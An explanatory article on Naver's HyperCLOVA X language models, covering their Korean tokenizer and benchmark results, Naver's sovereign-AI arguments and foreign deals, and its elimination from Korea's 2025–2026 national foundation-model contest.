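# Naver's HyperCLOVA X and its sovereign AI strategy

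## HyperCLOVA X and the case for a Korean-language model, 2021 to 2024

HyperCLOVA X is a family of large language models that the South Korean internet company Naver launched in August 2023. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise, translate and write code. Naver promotes HyperCLOVA X as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can own, run and control itself. People disagree about how much of that AI the country has to build domestically.

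Lee Hae-jin founded Naver in June 1999 and now chairs it. The company runs Korea's largest home-grown search portal, along with shopping, payments, maps and webcomics, and had revenue of 12.04 trillion won (about $9 billion) in 2025. Its users write much of what other Koreans later search for, posting it on Naver Blog, the discussion boards of Naver Café, and Naver's question-and-answer site, Knowledge iN, which opened in 2002. A subsidiary, Naver Cloud, trains HyperCLOVA X and sells it to businesses and governments.

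Choi Soo-yeon, Naver's chief executive, presented the model to the public. Kim Yu-won (spelled Kim Yoo-won in some English-language papers) heads Naver Cloud. At the time of the launch, Sung Nak-ho (also known as Nako Sung) led Naver Cloud's technical work on large models, and Ha Jung-woo ran its AI Innovation Center. Sung and Ha are researchers as well as spokesmen, and both helped write the paper that described Naver's first large model.

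### From HyperCLOVA to HyperCLOVA X

Naver announced the first HyperCLOVA model in May 2021, about a year after the American company OpenAI published GPT-3. According to Naver figures reported in VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model*, HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean data. Naver added on its website that 97 percent of the training data was Korean, and that the model gave the country "AI sovereignty" against models that work mostly in English or Chinese. Naver was therefore making the sovereignty argument before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

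*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller version with 82 billion parameters and a corpus of 561.8 billion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). Blogs supplied 273.6 billion tokens, online communities 83.3 billion, news 73.8 billion, comments 41.1 billion and a Korean question-and-answer site 27.3 billion. About three quarters of the corpus came from ordinary users. The paper also reports that Korean made up less than 0.02 percent of GPT-3's training text by character count, so it is believable that HyperCLOVA's training text contained thousands of times as much Korean.

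Naver kept using the number 6,500 after the comparison had changed. In February 2023 Kim Yu-won announced HyperCLOVA X at a developers' conference, and Baek (2023) reported in The Korea Times that it had learned 6,500 times more Korean than ChatGPT. At the August launch the comparison was with GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not disclose what GPT-3.5 was trained on, so nobody outside the company could have calculated this ratio. According to an article on the European Commission's Futurium platform, HyperCLOVA X's whole training set was 6,500 times the size of GPT-3's. That is almost certainly a mistake, since Kim and colleagues had assembled the 2021 corpus to be comparable in size to GPT-3's.

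Choi unveiled HyperCLOVA X at a conference in Seoul on 24 August 2023. The public could try CLOVA X, a chatbot like ChatGPT, from 4 p.m. that day. Cue:, a search service that answers long questions in conversation, was due in September. Baek (2023), in *Naver's HyperCLOVA X offers enhanced AI experience*, listed a writing tool for bloggers and other creators and an advertising tool. He also reported Sung's example of a parent planning a trip to Jeju Island. CLOVA X would give current suggestions, then suggest a child-friendly rental car near the airport, which the parent could book through a connected service. For companies, Naver had Project Connect X, an office tool, and Neurocloud, a version with stronger security. Choi said that Naver would earn money from business customers first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Most Korean AI of Naver* (2023).

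Choi put Naver's spending on AI at 1 trillion won over five years, a figure that covers all of its AI work, not the cost of training one model. Daum News' *Naver's HyperClova X AI unrivaled in Hangeul* (2023), a story from The Korea Herald, correctly converted this to $756 million. The Korea Times' *Naver launches upgraded Korean-based hyperscale AI service HyperCLOVA X* printed $754 billion, about a thousand times too high, and KED Global (2023) printed $3.8 billion.

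Naver based its case for HyperCLOVA X on the model's grasp of Korea. The company told KED Global that it had trained the model on five decades of news articles and nine years of blog posts, and that the model's Korean was better than ChatGPT's. In June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Unveil 'HyperCLOVA X' on August 24*, Ha had said that ChatGPT and Google's Bard recommended places that do not exist when asked about trips to the old royal cities of Buyeo and Gongju. At the launch, Sung reported that HyperCLOVA X won 75 percent of comparisons with GPT-3.5, but he gave no figure for the stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI had been selling for five months.

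Baek (2023) found mixed reactions to CLOVA X in the days after its launch. Users thought it was more accurate than foreign services but weaker on questions that called for a creative answer.

Sung also told reporters that companies that depended on OpenAI or Google would pay high costs and get lower performance. Cost can be measured by counting tokens, and performance by giving the models exams.

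### Korean word parts and the price of a token

Naver Cloud's researchers published details of the model in the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (April 2024). The mix of training data had changed since 2021. About a third was now Korean, a third was other languages, mainly English, and a third was code. The family had two models, the larger HCX-L and the smaller HCX-S.

The most distinctive part of HyperCLOVA X is its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. An English letter takes one byte, while a Korean syllable such as 한 (*han*) takes three. If the sample is mostly English, the vocabulary fills with English words, and Korean text remains split into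 fragments.

Korean grammar adds a second difficulty. The language builds words by attaching endings to stems. For example, *hakgyo* means "school", *hakgyo-eseo* means "at school", and *hakgyo-reul* is the form used when "school" is the object of a verb. A tokenizer that relies on frequency alone may create tokens that span the boundary between stem and ending. Naver's tokenizer therefore first uses a program to split the sentence at these boundaries and at spaces, then applies byte-pair encoding within each piece. Kim and colleagues had introduced this method for the 2021 model and reported that it improved results on Korean tasks.

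The team counted the tokens in 1,000 Korean web documents. The average document came to 676 tokens with Naver's tokenizer and 1,420 with GPT-4's. Both tokenizers had vocabularies of 100,000 entries, so Naver's advantage came from giving more entries to Korean. As a result, Naver's tokenizer used 3 percent more tokens than GPT-4's for English documents and 18 percent more for program code.

Suppliers usually charge by the token. If two companies both charged $10 per million tokens, reading the 1,000 Korean documents would cost $6.76 with Naver's tokenizer and $14.20 with GPT-4's, or 2.1 times as much. Using fewer tokens per document also lets a model take in more text at once. Naver trained HyperCLOVA X with a window of up to 32,768 tokens, which holds about 48 documents at its tokenizer's average of 676 tokens each, but would hold about 23 at GPT-4's average of 1,420. Actual prices per token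 differed between suppliers, so the dollar figures show the tokenizer's effect on cost rather than what a customer would pay.

This advantage shrank within weeks. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokenizer, and OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gave sample token counts for twenty languages. The Korean sample fell from 45 tokens to 27. A single two-sentence greeting is thin evidence, but if the same ratio held for Naver's test documents, the average would drop from 1,420 tokens to about 850. OpenAI would then need 1.26 times as many tokens as Naver, down from 2.1 times. OpenAI also halved the price per token relative to GPT-4 Turbo, its previous flagship. Together, the two changes cut the cost of processing the greeting by 70 percent.

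Naver's own later figures also show a smaller lead. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (January 2026), a report on a newer model, gives the average number of Korean characters per token, where higher is better. Naver's new tokenizer averaged 2.15 characters on general text, against 1.56 for tiktoken, OpenAI's public tokenizer software. On scientific and technical text, the figures were 2.18 and 1.90. OpenAI's tokenizer therefore needed 38 percent more tokens for general Korean and 15 percent more for technical Korean. The researchers did not name which of tiktoken's several vocabularies they used, so the comparison may not be with OpenAI's best. The two reports also used different texts.

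The tokenizer of Naver's 2025 model, HyperCLOVA X Think, averaged only 1.82 characters per token on general text, 17 percent better than tiktoken. To regain efficiency, the researchers changed their method. They started from an open tokenizer built mainly for English and code, such as tiktoken, deleted its Korean rules and little-used rules for other languages, and replaced them with rules from Naver's own Korean tokenizer. The result was again less efficient on code, using 19 percent more tokens than tiktoken. A saving of this size on Korean text is useful, but a competitor could cancel it by charging 30 percent less per token.

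### How well it knew Korean

The test scores below are from early 2024, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. The scores matter here because Naver used them to support its claim that its model was better at Korean.

*KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, taken from original Korean exams, mostly professional licensing tests. Earlier Korean tests of this kind were often translated from English and kept references to American law and slang. HAE-RAE is a smaller test of Korean vocabulary, history, general knowledge and reading.

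In its main tables, Naver Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* compares the model with open models, the largest of which is Meta's LLaMA 2 70B. The report includes GPT-4 only in a later section, on four tests, and KMMLU is not one of them. The table below therefore takes GPT-4's KMMLU score from Son and colleagues' paper and everything else from Naver's report.

| Test (percent correct) | HyperCLOVA X, largest model | LLaMA 2 70B | GPT-4 |
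|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 53.40 | 40.28 | 59.95 |
| HAE-RAE | 84.14 | 57.80 | 65.60 |
| KoBigBench (Naver's in-house Korean test) | 78.68 | 48.69 | 78.38 |
| MMLU (English exams) | 67.98 | 69.27 | no score |
| BIG-Bench Hard (English reasoning) | 53.51 | 53.33 | 64.26 |
| AGIEval (English admission and licensing exams) | 53.25 | 52.39 | 60.00 |
| Natural Questions (facts, in English) | 24.07 | 37.09 | no score |

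The claim holds up well against LLaMA 2 70B. HyperCLOVA X led by 13 points on KMMLU and by 26 on HAE-RAE, and its average over the three English exam and reasoning tests was practically the same, 58.25 to 58.33. When Naver's team asked Meta's model questions in Korean, about 98 percent of its replies were in English. HyperCLOVA X trailed by 13 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search engine queries, and by 12 on TriviaQA, a quiz test. The team attributed this to a lack of knowledge of Western culture, since both sets of questions come from English-speaking communities.

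LLaMA 2 was easy to beat in Korean, however. Son and colleagues estimated that only 0.06 percent of its training data, about 1.2 billion tokens, was Korean. Surprisingly, it still scored 40 percent on KMMLU, where guessing gives 25. Polyglot-Ko, which was trained only on Korean and on more than a hundred times as much Korean text, scored 29. Qwen-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained mainly on English and Chinese, scored 50.83, less than three points behind HyperCLOVA X. Most KMMLU questions test general knowledge that happens to be in Korean, and large-scale training helps a lot with those. When two of the authors checked a sample of 450 questions, they judged that about a fifth required knowledge of Korean customs, society or law.

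Adapting an existing model was also a cheaper way to get good Korean than building one from scratch. Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 43.90 on KMMLU. After Korean developers trained it on another 40 billion tokens, about 7 percent of the size of Naver's 2021 corpus, it scored 50.46. The adapted model fell further behind HyperCLOVA X on questions that require Korean knowledge, scoring 45 percent to its 50. Naver's approach therefore had an advantage on Korean subject matter, but a much smaller one than a ratio of 6,500 to one would suggest.

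The comparison with GPT-4 is closer to what Naver had promised at the launch, and the results are mixed. Naver Cloud's team wrote that the model's Korean reasoning was "unparalleled by any existing closed and open-source models". On HAE-RAE, HyperCLOVA X scored 18.5 points higher than GPT-4. Most of the lead came from vocabulary, where it scored 82 percent to GPT-4's 38 on loan words and 87 percent to 44 on standard terminology. It also led on history, 94 to 80. The two models tied at 81 percent in reading comprehension, and GPT-4 was a point ahead on general knowledge. HyperCLOVA X beat both GPT-4 and Google's translation service on an automatic measure of English-to-Korean translation quality.

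GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than HyperCLOVA X on KMMLU, so leaving this test out of the comparison made Naver's model look stronger. HyperCLOVA X averaged 81.4 to GPT-4's 72.0 on HAE-RAE and KoBigBench alone. Including KMMLU changes the averages to 72.1 and 68.0, which cuts the lead from over nine points to about four. The averages that include KMMLU are approximate because the two papers used different releases of GPT-4, from June 2023 and January 2024. Four of the nine people who wrote the KMMLU paper worked at Naver Cloud, so a bias against Naver's model is unlikely.

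Naver's team also cited that paper for the claim that HyperCLOVA X beats GPT-4 on the KMMLU questions specific to Korea. The paper's table shows GPT-4 slightly ahead on these 1,305 questions, with 51.21 percent to HyperCLOVA X's 50.00. HyperCLOVA X led on the cultural questions, 47.9 to 41.6, but trailed on the legal ones, 50.7 to 52.3. The legal result does not fit well with Choi's description of a model that understands Korea's laws and systems. By subject, HyperCLOVA X was clearly ahead in Korean history, 42 to 35 (the paper's introduction gives 44 to 35), and in patents, 52 to 43. GPT-4 led in most other subjects, including accounting, 71 to 46.

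One experiment in the same paper favours Naver more than the headline scores do. Son and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering 4,104 of the harder questions. HyperCLOVA X's score rose from 17 to 27 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 31 to 25 percent, with its largest drop, from 33 to 20, in the humanities and social sciences. The researchers suggest that a model with little Korean training may pick the right option but be unable to explain a Korean matter soundly in Korean. If they are right, multiple-choice scores understated the value of Korean data for users who wanted explanations. To show the models how to reason, the researchers used worked examples that they had selected and corrected from drafts by GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X. Other examples might have given different results.

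In the spring of 2024, HyperCLOVA X outperformed GPT-4 on Korean vocabulary, history and customs, and used half as many tokens to process Korean text. GPT-4 did better on Korean professional exams and on reasoning in English. Naver's lead in Korean lasted only until the next generation of American models. In August 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *GPT-5 Doubles Speed on Simple Questions... Korean Language Skills Also Evolve* reported that OpenAI's new model had passed expert level on Korean-language benchmarks.

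## Selling sovereign AI to Korea and to foreign governments, 2023 to 2026

As American models got better at Korean, customers had less reason to choose HyperCLOVA X for its test scores. Naver's leaders made other arguments for it, about who holds a country's data, who can cut off its AI, and whose version of history its people learn. They used the same arguments to sell AI abroad.

### The arguments for sovereign AI

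Naver's 2023 article on Futurium defined sovereign AI as infrastructure and a model that let a country or company "fully own and control its data under its policy", instead of following a uniform global standard or handing the data to a particular company. Naver cited a British plan from March 2023 to invest more than £900 million in AI, including a "BritGPT", as evidence of worldwide demand. The definition does not require a country to train the model itself, a condition that the Korean science ministry later added for its own project. It also covers companies, which suited Naver because it sells to both governments and companies.

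At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, Kim Yu-won, the head of Naver Cloud, argued for control of data by citing the secure Neurocloud systems used by the Bank of Korea and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, according to Naver (2025). Both institutions have reason to keep their documents off a foreign company's servers. A month later he criticised Amazon, Google and Microsoft for asking Korea to relax its rules on separating public-sector cloud networks. "They should meet our standards," he said, according to Asia Economy's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO*. Naver competes with all three for public contracts, so the rules he defended also protected its sales.

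In 2023 Naver complained mainly about the price of using foreign models for Korean text, but that complaint lost much of its force the next year. Kim put more weight on access. At the April 2025 event, he said that "having a nation's fate determined by the order of the U.S. President" was not sovereignty. He gave the example of Ukraine, where American satellites became critical infrastructure during the war, according to Bizhankook's *Naver's HyperCLOVA X Goes Open Source*. Ukraine's experience shows that the danger is real for communications, but a language model is easier to replace than a satellite network because several companies sell similar models.

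Kim was speaking at the release of HyperCLOVA X SEED, three small open-weight models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Open-weight models can be downloaded, and the licence for these allowed commercial use but excluded large competitors. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own computers whatever the developer does, so the release gave Korean firms some protection against losing access. A downloaded American or Chinese model offers the same protection and also keeps data in Korea, although its users still depend on a foreign developer for better versions. This weakens both the data argument and the access argument for training a model in Korea.

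Naver's cultural argument was that models trained mostly on English text misunderstand other countries. The Futurium article described a Korean joke in which someone asked ChatGPT about the time King Sejong, a fifteenth-century ruler, threw a MacBook, and ChatGPT made up a story about it. That example shows a model inventing facts, which can happen on any subject. Asia Economy's *Only Sovereign AI Survives* (2024) gave a better example, in which American AI calls the sea between Korea and Japan the Sea of Japan, while Koreans call it the East Sea. More knowledge of Korea would not settle which name to use, because that depends on whose usage the model follows.

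Lee Hae-jin presented the cultural argument as one about safety at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, a meeting of governments and leading AI companies. He said that a search engine shows many results while an AI usually gives one answer, a difference he thought mattered most for children and teenagers. He argued that if a few AIs dominate the present, people's idea of the past will shrink to what those AIs tell them, and this will shape the future. He quoted George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, "Who controls the past controls the future." In the text that Naver published, he concluded that "we need to have many different AI models that represent different perspectives".

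Safety at such meetings more often means preventing AI from causing serious physical harm or escaping human control. Lee's concern is a reasonable addition, but his remedy only partly addresses it. A Korean pupil who asks only HyperCLOVA X about a historical dispute also gets one answer. Many national models help that pupil only if they consult several, or if their own model explains more than one view. A government that commissions a model may prefer that it give the official view. Lee raised the concern again after Naver's shareholders' meeting in March 2025, saying it was "very sad" that the world used only one or two AIs, according to Asia Economy's *Chairman Lee Hae-jin*.

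In Asia Economy's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage* (2024), Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, called sovereign AI the right approach for a company that could not match OpenAI or Microsoft in size. But Kim found it "somewhat uncomfortable" that Naver rather than the government had started the debate, because people might see this as Naver asking for state help. Kim wanted the government to support a consortium, since a policy that saved only Naver would create a domestic monopoly.

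In November 2025, Kim Yu-won described a "Sovereign 2.0" that extended sovereign AI from language and culture to industry and daily life, according to Bizhankook.

### What Naver offered other countries

Choi Soo-yeon described the export plan at a business forum on Jeju in July 2024. She said Naver wanted to draw on its experience with Korean to "support many countries around the world in securing sovereign AI". Naver proposed to supply whatever a customer needed, from data centres, supercomputers and cloud services to the model and the applications that run on it. Kim Yu-won was looking for places with "a very strong will for sovereignty" that lacked the technology. Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver's AI research, called sovereign AI a business model in an August 2024 interview with MLex (2024).

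Sung Nak-ho gave the most ambitious version of the plan in an interview with Asia Economy on 11 August 2025. He said Koreans had once found it unimaginable that their country would export nuclear power plants and weapons, but it now exported both, and AI could be next. He called the contest between the United States and China a "golden time", a Korean expression for the short period when action can still succeed. Naver would build a separate AI ecosystem for each customer, focusing on countries that "do not wish to be technologically dependent on the US". Sung also wanted Korea to relax its data rules, and noted that Chinese factories collect data by having workers wear smart glasses. Naver thus wanted more freedom to use Korean data itself while favouring strict rules on foreign access to it.

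Naver's leaders also said that hardly anyone else could make such an offer. Kim claimed in April 2025 that Korea was almost the only country besides the United States and China with the necessary capabilities. A year earlier, Naver had called itself the only company outside the American and Chinese giants with the technology and infrastructure to manage expensive language models efficiently. But other countries also had model developers, including Mistral in France, Silo AI in Finland and Krutrim in India. Naver's claim is more convincing for models and infrastructure together, since the company had trained its own large model and had run data centres and a public cloud for years.

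### What Naver sold

Most of Naver's foreign announcements were about memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intent that do not normally oblige anyone to buy anything. The table separates them from contracts. The outcomes come mainly from Money Today's *Thai 'LLM' Development Completed* (2026), which reviewed the deals in August 2026.

| Date | Partner and subject | Type | Value | Outcome by late 2026 |
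|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Telkom and Cisco, Indonesia | Memorandum | Not disclosed | No current work |
| October 2023 | Saudi municipal affairs ministry, digital twins of five cities | Contract | About $100 million, unconfirmed by Naver | Three cities complete |
| March 2024 | Aramco Digital, cloud, super app and Arabic model | Memorandum | Not disclosed | No reported contract |
| May 2024 | Converge ICT, Philippines, cloud and AI | Memorandum | Not disclosed | No current work |
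| September 2024 | SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, Arabic model, cloud, data centres and robots | Memorandum | Not disclosed | No reported contract |
| February 2025 | Rebellions, a Korean chip designer, Arabic model | Memorandum | Not disclosed | No progress |
| May 2025 | Siam AI, Thailand, Thai model and tourism agent | Memorandum, then paid project | Not disclosed | Complete at end of 2025 |
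| May 2025 | National Housing Company, Saudi Arabia, Naver Innovation | Joint venture | Not disclosed | Active, main app due in 2026 |
| May 2026 | Saudi digital twins, second phase | Contract | Not disclosed | No published completion date |
| November 2026 | American AI company, computing services | Contract | 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) | First supply due in 2027 |

### Saudi Arabia

Naver's first large contract in the Middle East was for digital twins, detailed computer models of real places that planners can use to simulate a flood or follow changes in a city. In October 2023 Naver announced that it would build and operate digital twins of Riyadh, Medina, Jeddah, Dammam and Mecca over five years, and said its technology could copy a city with an error of about 10 centimetres. The company did not give a price, but KED Global's *Naver secures $100 mn digital twin project in Saudi Arabia*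 put it at about $100 million, citing sources that included the Korean presidential office.

In 2025 Naver completed digital twins of Mecca, Medina and Jeddah, covering more than 920,000 buildings over 6,800 square kilometres. In August 2026 the Saudi Digital Government Authority approved the platform as the national standard for local governments, and the ministry urged municipalities to give it priority, according to The Korea Times' *Naver wins Saudi approval for national digital twin platform*. Naver had hoped in 2023 that the project would lead to sales of HyperCLOVA X and sovereign cloud services, but it led first to more mapping work.

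The joint venture, Naver Innovation, grew out of that work. Naver Cloud and the digital arm of the state-owned National Housing Company agreed to fund it together and to build a map-based "super app", which combines many everyday services such as housing and transport (Naver, 2025). The housing company has announced a project worth about 70 billion won (roughly $50 million) for the venture to carry out. Naver describes the figure as the total project size and does not count it as a confirmed contract.

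In September 2026 Naver Innovation signed tentative memoranda with eight partners, including the American company Meta, according to 현 (2026), in *네이버, 사우디서 MOU 8건…예약·결제에 우주까지 '슈퍼앱' 확장*. The venture and Wddk, a Saudi restaurant-booking service, agreed to examine whether they could connect bookings, payments and discounts, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, 사우디서 예약·결제 통합 서비스 구축 추진*.

Naver made much less progress with an Arabic language model, the part of the Saudi plan closest to its idea of sovereign AI. Within a year, it signed three memoranda that mentioned such a model. The first, with Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the Saudi oil company, followed only two months of talks. The second was an agreement with SDAIA to develop an Arabic model and related services. The third was with Rebellions, and Money Today reported in August 2026 that nothing more had come of it. The same report listed no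 paid work on an Arabic model for any Saudi customer.

SDAIA already had an Arabic model, ALLaM, when it signed a memorandum with Naver in September 2024. IBM (2024) had announced in May that ALLaM was running on IBM's AI platform. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*, SDAIA developed the 2024 versions, which had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 2. One of them became available on Microsoft's cloud in September 2024.

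In May 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain, which took over ALLaM. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, had signed the memorandum with Naver when he was head of Aramco Digital. In August 2025 Humain released a chatbot based on ALLaM 34B, an Arabic model that more than 120 specialists had built in the kingdom (Humain, 2025). Middle East AI News described the model as trained from scratch, meaning that it did not start from another model's weights. Amin called the project "sovereign AI", the term Naver used for its own offer.

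Saudi Arabia turned to American companies for computing equipment and services. Humain's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an American customer.

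Naver was therefore right that Saudi Arabia wanted its own AI, but the country had the money and staff to build the model itself. It also did not fit Sung's description of a country that wanted to avoid dependence on the United States. Kim Myung-joo had likewise expected demand from Middle Eastern countries with "antipathy toward the U.S.", but the Saudis bought from American firms on a large scale. They chose Naver for digital twins, for which the ministry had compared suppliers and praised Naver's system for its speed and ability to scale.

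### Thailand and the stalled agreements

Naver's first paid project to build a foreign country's language model was in Thailand. In March 2025, Naver promised successful projects in Southeast Asia within the year, working with Nvidia to find local partners. Two months later, it signed a memorandum with Siam AI, a private Thai company that sells computing power for AI, to develop a Thai language model and an AI agent for tourism by December. Naver Cloud completed the project at the end of the year, and the Thai model is open for others to use.

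Naver thus kept its promise in one country. The price remains secret, and the model's quality is hard to judge because Money Today gave no test scores or user numbers. A rough guide to the cost of such work is the 300 million baht (about $9 million) that Siam AI put into a Thai model with a state research agency in June 2025, according to Leesa-nguansuk (2025), in *Tie-up to develop Thai large language model*. It is unclear whether this was the model that Naver helped build. Sung spoke in August 2025 of working with the Thai government, but Naver's agreement was with Siam AI.

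Naver's memoranda in the Philippines and Indonesia did not lead to contracts. Naver Cloud told Money Today that each side's business direction and priorities had changed after signing. Naver Cloud executives also met the German telecoms company Deutsche Telekom in 2023 and 2024 but did not reach a memorandum. A Moroccan data centre, whose first 40-megawatt stage was due in 2025, had made no progress by August 2026. Money Today concluded in *Naver's 'AI Export' Bears First Fruit in Thailand* that not all of the large memoranda had produced contracts and revenue. Of Naver's publicly announced language-model agreements abroad, it found that only the Thai project had been completed.

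Naver's largest foreign sale in these years went to an American company. In the summer of 2026, Naver announced an "AI factory", a group of data centres based on its site in the Korean city of Sejong, to meet demand for sovereign AI in Asia and the Middle East. The first customer was the American company, which specialises in inference (running trained models for users). It agreed to pay 2 trillion won for services using 20 megawatts of capacity, according to *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm* (Lee, 2026). That is about fifteen times the reported value of the first Saudi contract. The deal shows that foreign companies will pay for Naver's data centres, but it provides little evidence about demand for AI free of American suppliers.

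### Exchanging one foreign supplier for another

HyperCLOVA X is foreign technology in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, so a government there that buys it from Naver still depends on a foreign company. Naver's Kim Yu-won raised the same objection in April 2025, when reporters asked him about KT, a Korean telecoms company that planned to develop a Korean AI with Microsoft. "Simply importing foreign technology and rebranding it as sovereign is absurd," he said.

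Kim gave his best answer a month later, when he announced the Thai agreement. In the text that Naver released, he said the core of the agreement was to help Thailand with "developing and operating AI models domestically with technological capabilities and control". Naver would share its methods so that the Thais could work independently. By August 2026 Naver Cloud was defining sovereign AI in similar terms, as the ability to build, operate and control AI that suits a country's language, culture and rules. On this view, sovereignty depends on whether the customer could carry on without the supplier.

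The Thai project meets part of that standard because the model is openly available, so Naver cannot take it back or raise its price. Training a better successor without Naver's help would be a harder test, and the first model does not show that Siam AI could pass it. The Saudi digital twins leave the customer more dependent, because Naver both builds and operates the platform, and each municipality that adopts the national standard makes changing suppliers more expensive. The joint venture gives a Saudi state company a share in the business, which only partly reduces this dependence. Sung's comparison with nuclear plants does not support Naver's case, since buyers of reactors often rely on the seller for parts and maintenance for decades.

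Naver could also argue that Korea is a less threatening supplier than the United States or China because it has less power to pressure its customers. That is a fair point for a small country choosing among foreign suppliers, although Naver's dependence on Nvidia leaves Washington some influence. However, it only supports spreading risk, which is less than the full ownership and control Naver promised in 2023. KT could also give Kim the answer he gave for Thailand, and promise that Koreans would run and control what it built with Microsoft. If local control can make Naver's technology sovereign in Thailand, KT's use of American technology does not by itself make its plan absurd.

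## Naver in Korea's national AI model project, 2025 to 2026

In January 2026 the South Korean science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a state-funded contest to build Korean models. Naver's entry used components that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained. Nine months earlier, Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yu-won, had mocked KT for planning to build a Korean AI on Microsoft's technology.

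### How the contest worked

The ministry announced the project in June 2025. It wanted Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build applications on) in case American or Chinese companies suddenly raised their prices or withdrew their licences. The target was for them to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to ZUM News.

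Fifteen consortia applied, and on 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and the university KAIST reached the final stage but were not chosen, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The ministry planned to eliminate one team about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and to support those two through 2027.

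*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams to use, so Naver was both a competitor and a supplier. The government spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news and broadcasts for all five teams to share, and gave each team about $2 million to buy its own.

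Two senior officials came from companies in the contest. Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI, had run Naver's AI research, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had headed LG AI Research. When reporters asked in January 2026 about favouritism in letting eliminated teams apply again, the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the ministry was not favouring any company. Naver was eliminated in the first round and LG AI Research came first, so the results show no general pattern of favouring officials' former companies.

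The ministry's call for proposals required that "the model must be domestically developed from design to pre-training", with no licensing problems over other companies' models. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The ministry also ruled out fine-tuned foreign models, meaning those trained a little further for a new purpose. These conditions are clear enough for a model that handles only text. But a model that also handles images and sound combines several networks, and the ministry had not specified whether a team had to train all of them itself.

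### Naver's two entries

Naver Cloud released two open-weight models for the contest on 29 December 2025. HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think has about 32 billion parameters, reads text and images, and reasons step by step before it answers. HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni is smaller but omnimodal, meaning it can both take in and produce text, images and speech. Naver was the only contestant to present an omnimodal model.

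The language model in 32B Think represents each text token as a list of 5,120 numbers. For pictures, a vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes lists of numbers that describe their contents. A small adapter then converts these lists to the length the language model uses, and the model's 72 layers process picture and text in one sequence. An image takes up the space of at most 3,000 text tokens.

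The Omni model has to produce pictures and sound as well as understand them, so it represents each in two ways, according to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). Encoders supply detailed lists of numbers for understanding. Separate tokenizers turn pictures and speech into codes from a fixed list, which the model can predict one after another, as it does words. A second of speech becomes 25 codes, chosen from 6,561 possible ones, and a picture becomes a 27-by-27 grid of codes. Decoders turn the predicted codes back into sound or pixels.

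Naver took several of these parts from other developers. The table follows the two technical papers and Naver's public statements.

| Part | Used in | Origin | Naver's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both | Naver | Pre-trained by Naver |
| Vision encoder | Both | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL | Trained further |
| Audio encoder | 8B Omni | Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which started from OpenAI's Whisper | None, kept frozen |
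| Vision tokenizer | 8B Omni | TA-Tok, built on Google's SigLIP 2 | None, kept frozen |
| Vision decoder | 8B Omni | Naver, on a design similar to TA-Tok's decoders | Trained from scratch |

The test results were good for models of this size, especially in Korean. 32B Think scored 87.4 percent on HAE-RAE, a test of Korean vocabulary and culture, against 64.3 for EXAONE 4.0 32B, a text-only model from Naver's rival LG. LG's model led 75.2 to 71.3 on the professional exams of KMMLU. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* describes KoBALT, a grammar test, as the exception to Naver's lead over LG in Korean, but the paper's own table shows Naver ahead on KoBALT and behind on KMMLU.

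NAVER (2025) also announced that 32B Think had earned the top grade in the main subjects of that year's college entrance exam, solving the questions directly from images. In mathematics it scored between 89 and 92, depending on the elective, and the cutoff for the top grade was 85 to 87. The researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. They gave the model images only for questions that depended on a diagram, and text for the rest. Students get one attempt, so the scores overstate how well the model would do under exam conditions.

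The Omni model scored 64.9 percent on KMMLU-Pro, another Korean professional test, while Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen2.5-Omni scored 31.1. Thirty listeners rated its Korean speech at 4.22 out of 5, nearly the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.20. In English, Gemini scored higher, at 4.44 to 3.94.

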